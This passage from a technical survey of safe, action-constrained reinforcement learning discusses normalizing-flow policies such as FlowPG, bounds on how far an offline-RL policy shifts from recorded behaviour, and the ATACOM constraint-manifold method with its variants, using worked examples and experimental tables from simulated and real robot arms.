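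Once the flow f has learned from these samples, its weights stay fixed. A DDPG policy μ outputs an input for the flow, and training passes the gradient of the value estimate back through f:

∇J = E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇f · ∇μ(s) ]

Because f is invertible, its matrix of derivatives does not erase any direction of the gradient, as projection does.

A Gaussian base caused many violations because the policy could choose inputs far from the centre, where the flow often produced forbidden actions. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore switched to a uniform base between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, with slightly blurred edges so that the flow could learn from it. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) had bounded the base distribution for a similar reason when learning from recorded data.

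The paper compares FlowPG with DDPG plus projection and with NFWPO, which uses Frank–Wolfe optimisation to find updates within the allowed set. Over ten seeds, FlowPG earned higher returns than both on Reacher and bike sharing, and about the same as NFWPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. It trained two to three times faster than NFWPO. DDPG plus projection was faster still but earned lower returns. Fitting the flow beforehand took between 10 minutes and two hours.

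### When the flow misses the allowed set

A learned flow maps only approximately onto the allowed actions. The researchers measured how often random inputs gave an allowed action and what share of the allowed actions the flow could produce.

| Task | Inputs that give an allowed action | Allowed actions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| HalfCheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopper | 87.89% | 81.61% |
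| Walker2d | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bike sharing | 85.56% | 82.35% |

FlowPG therefore keeps projection as a backup. If the flow's output breaks the limit, a solver finds the nearest allowed action and the robot executes that instead. Only the solver guarantees that the executed action is allowed, and the violation rates in both of the team's papers on action limits measure how often it was needed. FlowPG had the fewest violations on every task except Walker2d, and about a tenth as many as the other methods on Reacher and HalfCheetah.

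The backup does not fix the learning signal. The policy's update uses the flow's uncorrected output, but the value estimate was trained only on allowed actions, so it has to extrapolate when that output falls outside the allowed set. The backup also cannot make up for missing coverage. On HalfCheetah, the flow cannot produce 22% of the allowed actions, and the best one may be among them.

Accuracy on random inputs can also be a poor guide to accuracy during policy training, because the policy does not choose the flow's inputs at random. In later tests by the same team, FlowPG needed correction on 61% of HalfCheetah steps and NFWPO on 10%, which reverses the ranking in the first paper. This is possibly because the power limit depends on joint speed, so the allowed set shrinks as the robot runs faster, and a good policy spends most of its time running fast. The published algorithm also adds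 exploration noise to the flow's input without clipping the result, which can push the input outside the range on which the flow was trained.

### Training the flow from constraint violations

The later tests come from Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which removes the need for sample actions. The method draws inputs û from a standard Gaussian, passes them through the flow and measures CV, the amount by which each resulting action breaks the constraints. Training minimizes

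E[ λ · CV(f(û, s), s) − log|det J| ]

The first term pulls actions into the allowed set, and the second spreads them out to fill it. The ideal result is a density proportional to exp(−λ · CV), which is flat inside the set and falls off steeply outside. With the paper's λ of 1,000 and an allowed range from 0 to 0.5, this density has a weight of 0.5 inside the range and 0.001 beyond each end, so even a perfectly trained flow would put 0.4% of its actions outside.

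The new method uses SAC, which needs the density of the action for its randomness bonus. If the flow turns Gaussian inputs into uniformly distributed actions, the Gaussian density divided by |det J| is the same everywhere in a given state. It follows that log|det J| equals −‖û‖²/2 plus a constant, and the log-density of the action becomes

log π(a|s) ≈ log μ(û|s) + ‖û‖²/2 + K(s)

where μ(û|s) is now the policy's density for the input. SAC can use this formula without computing any derivatives of the flow. The shortcut depends on how even the flow's output is. For the motor command, it would be exact for a = 0.5 · Φ(u), where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution, because that map gives a density of 2 everywhere. It would be wrong for the sigmoid. In the experiments, SAC struggled to learn on every task when the researchers left out the ‖û‖²/2 term.

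The table shows the percentage of training steps that needed correction, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task and limit | SAC with projection | NFWPO | FlowPG | New flow with DDPG | New flow with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, disc | 16.5 | 22.7 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, ring | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, shell | 77.7 | 74.9 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Hopper, two limits at once | 7.8 | 2.1 | 53.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
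| Walker2d, power | 11.7 | 4.5 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 34.9 | 5.0 |

FlowPG also uses DDPG, so the fourth and fifth columns of numbers help separate the effect of the new flow from that of the change of algorithm. The flow accounts for most of the improvement in the first five rows, but on HalfCheetah over half of the improvement came from switching to SAC.

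Returns were about the same as for projection. On the ring and shell, where finding the nearest allowed action is hard, the new method with SAC ran about ten times faster than the projection methods and at least twice as fast as FlowPG. Speeds were similar on the other tasks.

Brahmanage and colleagues also tried limits on the robot's state, for which they had no formula in terms of the action. They let a random policy act with no safeguard against violations, then used the data to fit a linear model of how actions change each cost. The backup solver relies on the same imperfect model, so it could not prevent every violation. In two tasks where a spaceship had to avoid walls, 12% and 11% of training episodes ended in a violation with their method, compared with 24% and 14% for SAC with projection.

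### Flows built by hand

For simple constraints, an engineer can write down the map instead of learning it. SAC does this by passing a Gaussian sample through tanh to keep each action between −1 and 1. *Reverse Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same function to bound the actions of a more flexible policy, and includes the determinant in its target density.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several constraints, with one hand-built step for each. It provides functions that squeeze the whole action space into a box, a sphere or an ellipsoid. In the test, a point had to reach a series of goals without hitting an obstacle or letting its battery fall below 20%. One step limited movement to a rectangle free of obstacles, and the other limited it to a circle that shrank and moved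 towards a charging station as the battery ran down.

Over three seeds, the agent learned as fast as one with no constraints and stayed almost perfectly within the constraints from the start. Agents that learned the constraints through penalties often broke them early in training. The comparison favours the hand-built flow, which had the map of the obstacles and a rule for recharging built in.

Only the constraint enforced by the last step in the chain is certain to hold. Rietz and colleagues use this to rank constraints, putting the most important last. The final actions can break the other constraints even when it is possible to satisfy them all, although Rietz and colleagues state otherwise. Suppose one constraint requires a to lie between 0.4 and 1, and a more important one requires it to lie between 0 and 0.5. If the last step is 0.5 · sigmoid, it maps the range from 0.4 to 1 onto 0.30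 to 0.37. Every action then breaks the first constraint, even though anything from 0.4 to 0.5 would satisfy both.

### Limiting the shift in the base space

A flow fitted to recorded behaviour can also limit how far a new policy moves from that behaviour. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* (ICML 2026) does this for policies that learn from a fixed dataset. Its flow gives more weight to feasible behaviour, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to identify the states from which a violation is still avoidable. A second network then improves the policy by changing the distribution of the flow's inputs, within a limit on its divergence from the base distribution. The paper derives upper bounds on the total variation and Wasserstein distances between the resulting action distributions. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, and Wasserstein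 distance measures how far the actions have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The one-motor example shows how such bounds work. If the policy shifts the mean of u from 0 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. A standard inequality limits the total variation to √(0.125/2) = 0.25, so the probability of any event, including a violation, can change by at most 25 percentage points. The slope of the map never exceeds 0.125, so the actions move by at most 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.06.

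Neither bound requires the decoder to be invertible. No decoder can increase the KL divergence or the total variation between two distributions, and the Wasserstein bound requires only a limit on the decoder's slope. Invertibility makes the KL divergence equal in latent and action space, because the determinants cancel in the ratio of densities. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this equality to calculate the divergence between two action distributions from a short formula for Gaussians. They also run the flow backwards to find the latent input that produces each recorded action, so they can train the value estimate directly on latent inputs.

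All of this measures distance from the flow's learned approximation of the data. As *LASER* (2026) warns, a poorly trained decoder can produce actions outside the support of the data, and limiting its inputs does not correct that.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the geometric method on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks with three seeds each, averaging costs over episodes. The method's average cost stayed within the limit on every task, reaching at most 54% of it. The latent policy of Koirala and colleagues exceeded the limit on eight tasks. But the geometric method earned less reward, averaging 0.42 on the driving tasks compared with 0.71 for the latent policy. Wang and Zhang's own method had a higher reward than the geometric method, at 0.58, and a lower cost, so the geometric method may be more cautious than necessary.

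### Gaps, holes and sets that change

Like the continuous decoder in the pillar example, a flow cannot skip the unsafe middle. If the robot may steer between −1 and −0.3 or between 0.3 and 1, a flow with a uniform base must either leave out one side or cross the gap. If it crosses as its input goes from −0.01 to 0.01, 1% of random inputs steer the robot into the pillar, and the flow's slope there is 0.6/0.02 = 30. Crossing within a tenth of that input range cuts the share to 0.1% but raises the slope to 300.

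Steep slopes in the learned map make the policy's gradient erratic and weaken the Wasserstein bound. The bound in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) multiplies the squared distance by e^(2L), where L is the upper limit on how sharply the flow's velocity field can vary. With L = 3, that factor is about 400.

The Wasserstein distance is also questionable when the allowed set has a gap. Moving from −0.5 into the pillar at 0 counts as half the distance of moving to the safe side at +0.5. Xia and Sun make a similar point about recorded behaviour with several distant clusters. A strong Wasserstein penalty keeps the policy in one cluster, and a weak one lets it drift into the space between clusters. KL divergence does not depend on distance and penalises only actions that were rare in the data.

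A base distribution with two separate pieces would remove the mismatch, but the policy would then have to make a discrete choice between them. Holes are less of a problem, because a flow can cover nearly all of a ring by bending a strip round until its ends almost touch. This may be how the new flow got its violation rate on the Reacher ring down to 0.01%. But the two ends are close together as actions and far apart as inputs, so the policy cannot move smoothly across the join.

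Allowed sets that change with the state make the flow harder to learn. FlowPG was most accurate on Reacher, where the limit is the same in every state. The limits on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d depend on joint speeds, so the flow has to learn a different shape for every combination of speeds. With a hand-built map, an engineer can replace 0.5 · sigmoid(u) with b(s) · sigmoid(u), where b(s) is the current limit. If b(s) falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the action density rises tenfold and the gradient through the map shrinks to a tenth, so the policy learns most slowly in the states where the allowed range is smallest.

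## Moving along a constraint on the robot's state

An invertible map can keep every action within its limits, but a series of allowed actions can still take a robot into a forbidden state. Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall, approaches it at 9 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or 8.1 m, so it can still stop. The policy then accelerates at full power for half a second. This acceleration is within the motor's limits and the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is now 4.9 m from the wall, moving at 11.5 m/s, and needs 13.2 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

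This car can stop within distance d only if its speed is at most √(10d). Reachability analysis builds such limits into the set of feasible actions at each step. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) takes a more geometric approach called ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"). It passes the policy's output through a map that slows motion towards a boundary but does not restrict motion along it.

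### A point inside a circle

A point with coordinates x and y must stay within 1 m of the origin, and the policy controls its velocity (u₁, u₂). The constraint is

k = x² + y² − 1 ≤ 0

ATACOM first turns this inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left:

c = x² + y² − 1 + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The solutions form a surface called the constraint manifold. Here it is a dome over the disc, with height 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. As long as the point and its slack move along the dome, the point stays inside the circle.

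In the later version of the method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), the slack changes at a rate α(μ)·v, where v is an extra, virtual command. One choice for α is exp(βμ) − 1, which is zero at the boundary. The value of c then changes at the rate

2x·u₁ + 2y·u₂ + α(μ)·v

The coefficients form the Jacobian, J = [2x, 2y, α(μ)]. Any command (u₁, u₂, v) at right angles to J leaves c unchanged. These commands form a plane. The policy outputs two numbers, w, and a matrix B, whose columns span the plane, turns w into a command.

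At the position (r, 0), the first number moves the point outwards or inwards and the second moves it sideways. Sideways motion keeps its full speed. ATACOM multiplies the other component by

α / √(α² + 4r²)

With β = 4, this gives the following speeds.

| Distance from centre | Slack | Outward speed if the policy asks for 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.75 | 0.999 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 0.19 | 0.53 m/s |
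| 0.99 m | 0.02 | 0.04 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0 | 0 |

A smaller β makes the point start slowing further from the edge. A larger β interferes less with the policy, but the map then changes more sharply near the edge, so the control loop must run faster.

### Correcting drift and errors

The complete command has two further terms:

command = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bw

J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, which finds the smallest command that produces a given change in c. The drift ψ is the rate at which c would change with no command. If a wind blows the point outwards at 0.3 m/s, the first term cancels all of that motion at the edge, but only 0.21 m/s of it at 0.9 m, where the point still has some room. Liu and colleagues ignore drift that carries the robot away from a boundary, since it does no harm.

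The second term corrects errors that have already happened. A real controller holds each command for a short time, so a point moving sideways along the edge leaves the circle in a straight line. At 1 m/s, it ends up 0.2 mm outside after 0.02 seconds and 5 mm outside after 0.1 seconds. The correction makes c shrink at the rate λc. With λ = 10, it removes about 63% of the error in 0.1 seconds.

### The likelihood of a choice

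The policy can be an ordinary Gaussian over w. As with a frozen decoder, training treats w as the action, so the likelihood is easy to compute and any standard algorithm will work. The 2021 experiments used PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

In the circle example, one can also compute the density of the executed velocity. If w has a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, the velocity at 0.9 m is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.16 outwards and 0.3 sideways. Its density equals the density of w divided by 0.53. At the edge, the outward motion vanishes, so the velocity no longer has an ordinary two-dimensional density, but the density of w is unaffected.

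### When the policy controls acceleration

The circle example assumes that a command changes the velocity immediately. In the car, it changes only the acceleration. The position constraint then has a Jacobian of zero with respect to the command, so ATACOM has nothing to work with. Liu and colleagues replace the constraint k ≤ 0 with

κk + dk/dt ≤ 0

which also limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. For the car, this means v ≤ κd. With κ = 0.7, the car may drive at up to 7 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall. Following that limit down to a stop takes a deceleration of κ²d, which is 4.9 m/s² at first and falls as the car gets closer. With κ = 1, the limit would be 10 m/s and the car would need to brake at 10 m/s², twice what it can manage. The formula does not know about the brakes, so an engineer has to choose κ with them in mind.

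### Air hockey in simulation and on a real robot

The 2021 experiments were all simulated. In the simplest, a point had to stay on a circle, above a certain height and below a speed limit. ATACOM earned higher returns with smaller violations than either a version that only corrected errors or one that ended the episode after a large violation. ATACOM also did best on both measures when a three-jointed arm learned to hit an air hockey puck. However, it had the exact constraints and a perfect model of the arm, while one competitor, a safety layer, had to learn the constraints from data, so the result reflects that knowledge as much as the geometry.

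In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues moved to a seven-jointed KUKA arm with 21 constraints on its joints and its distance from the table. They trained SAC for 3 million simulated steps, with five runs per setting. When the model had the correct maximum joint speeds, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. They attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to the arm's imperfect tracking of its commands.

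On a real arm, the policy's success rate fell from 87% to 12%, because small errors in the arm's motion send the puck in the wrong direction. Training continued on the real table for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back.

| Controller on the real table | Shots that scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Same policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
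| Existing planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

Each evaluation had 100 episodes, so the improvement is far too large to be chance, although it comes from a single training run. After the first 500 episodes, the policy was worse than at the start because its value estimates still reflected the simulator. The largest violation in the evaluations was close to zero, which is strong evidence that the policy respects the constraints in a fast task with hard contacts, but it does not cover the training episodes, in which the policy explored more. Learning from scratch on the real arm would have taken over 100 hours, so much of the sample efficiency came from the simulator.

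### Enforcing the constraint in one direction only

The scaling in the circle example also slows movement away from the boundary. At 0.99 m, a policy that commands 1 m/s inwards gets only 0.04 m/s, so a robot that has reached a boundary has trouble leaving it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix this with a variant, ATACOM-DC. It compensates for drift, then checks which constraint values the sampled action would increase and applies the scaling only for those. The point at 0.99 m can then move inwards at the full 1 m/s, while its outward speed stays at 0.04 m/s.

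The sampled w is still Gaussian, so its likelihood is as easy to compute as before. The executed velocity is not Gaussian, because the map now compresses only the outward half of the distribution.

Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation, using SAC and 15 seeds. The tasks were air hockey with the KUKA arm, air hockey with a three-jointed arm, and following a moving target round a pillar with a quadrotor. They measured safety by episodic cost, the sum of the violation, max(k, 0), over every step.

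| | ATACOM-DC compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Learning speed | Faster on every task |
| Final performance | Better overall, most clearly with the KUKA arm, which scored more often and hit harder |
| Episodic cost, first epochs | Higher |
| Episodic cost, later | Lower or about the same |

Costs were close to zero for both versions throughout. Magliano and colleagues attribute the higher cost early on to the greater freedom of movement. This early cost matters most for a robot that learns on real hardware, because it comes when the policy is least trained. They also found small violations in the KUKA task, where the faster arm exposed errors in a model that left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

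Unconstrained SAC failed to learn the KUKA task at all. It performed better than ATACOM-DC on the quadrotor, and on the three-jointed arm when the policy controlled acceleration, but its final policy still broke the constraints. The constraints therefore reduced performance in those two tasks.

### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, whatever w the policy samples. The proof assumes differentiable constraints, a correct model of how commands change the state, and a controller that updates continuously. Some command within the motors' limits must also satisfy the equations. ATACOM-DC keeps the guarantee under the same conditions. The experiments show what happens when some of these conditions fail.

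To test ATACOM with a wrong model of the robot, the researchers gave it maximum joint speeds between 50% and 150% of the correct ones in simulated air hockey. Overestimates generally led to more violations, because the arm could not carry out the commands and the tracking controller cut them short. Underestimates were safer, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. If a robot's limits are uncertain, it is therefore better to underestimate them.

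For smaller errors, a theorem limits the violation but does not rule it out. If a disturbance changes the state by at most ω per second, and the constraint's gradient has length at most G, the violation settles at or below Gω/λ. In the circle example, a push of 0.1 m/s with λ = 10 gives a bound of 2 × 0.1/10 = 0.02, which corresponds to a point about 1 cm outside the circle. Raising λ tightens the bound, but a strong correction overshoots if it is held for too long.

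**ATACOM can work poorly when the control loop is slow.** The 2021 paper varied the time between corrections on the KUKA arm while the policy kept acting 50 times a second. The arm learned to hit the puck with intervals of 0.001 to 0.004 seconds. At 0.02 seconds, the correction term dominated the command and the arm learned poorly. Timing also matters when ATACOM filters the output of a large pretrained robot model, as in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025). The robot's state can change faster than such a model produces actions, so the safety layer has to run faster than the model.

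The drift term requires the velocity of any moving obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simple hand-written policy that steered a point toward a target among ten circling obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the point arrived in time without a collision.

| Top speed of obstacles, relative to the robot | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to stand still |
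|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

**Sometimes no safe command exists.** Even knowing the obstacles' exact velocities did not prevent every collision, because the robot cannot outrun faster obstacles or escape when several close in at once. ATACOM can handle only as many constraints at their limit as the robot has independent commands, which is two here. When more constraints reach their limit, it returns a least-squares compromise that keeps the robot moving but may break a constraint.

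A control barrier function, a common alternative, also limits how quickly a robot may approach a boundary. It usually solves for the nearest allowed command at every step, much like projection. On a simulated quadrotor, ATACOM was safer than a control barrier function and handled disturbances better. It was also faster to compute, but this saved only 7 minutes in a five-hour training run.

### Learning the constraint from data

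Working out a constraint that accounts for the future, like the car's speed limit, can be the hardest part. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested ATACOM on the three-jointed arm with a constraint that did not ensure that an arm in a safe state could stay safe. ATACOM then violated the constraints about as much as SAC with no protection.

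Their method, D-ATACOM, learns the long-term constraint instead. A network predicts the total future violation from each state,

V(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · max(k(s_t), 0) ]

and also how uncertain that total is. ATACOM then keeps the average of the worst outcomes below a threshold δ. For a Gaussian prediction with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the average of the worst 10% is 0.38. The algorithm raises δ when recent episodes have cost less than the allowed budget, and lowers it when they have cost more.

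Because the learned constraint keeps changing, the same w can produce different commands at different times, which would make a value estimate based on w unreliable. D-ATACOM therefore trains the value estimate on the executed action. It uses the change-of-variables formula to get the action density that SAC needs.

Günster and colleagues ran 25 seeds per task. When a wheeled robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm, D-ATACOM was the safest and most successful method. In air hockey, it was safer during training than the other methods that learned from violations, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower return because it hit cautiously near the table's edges.

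The network needs examples of violations to learn to predict them, so the robot must visit unsafe states during training. Günster and colleagues therefore still consider it difficult to train directly on a real robot. Magliano and colleagues found a partial remedy for the velocity-controlled arm, where looking ahead is unnecessary and the network can learn k itself, which is faster and more stable than learning V. With a fixed threshold and no unprotected warm-up phase, this version learned faster and more safely than the other learned constraints they tried.
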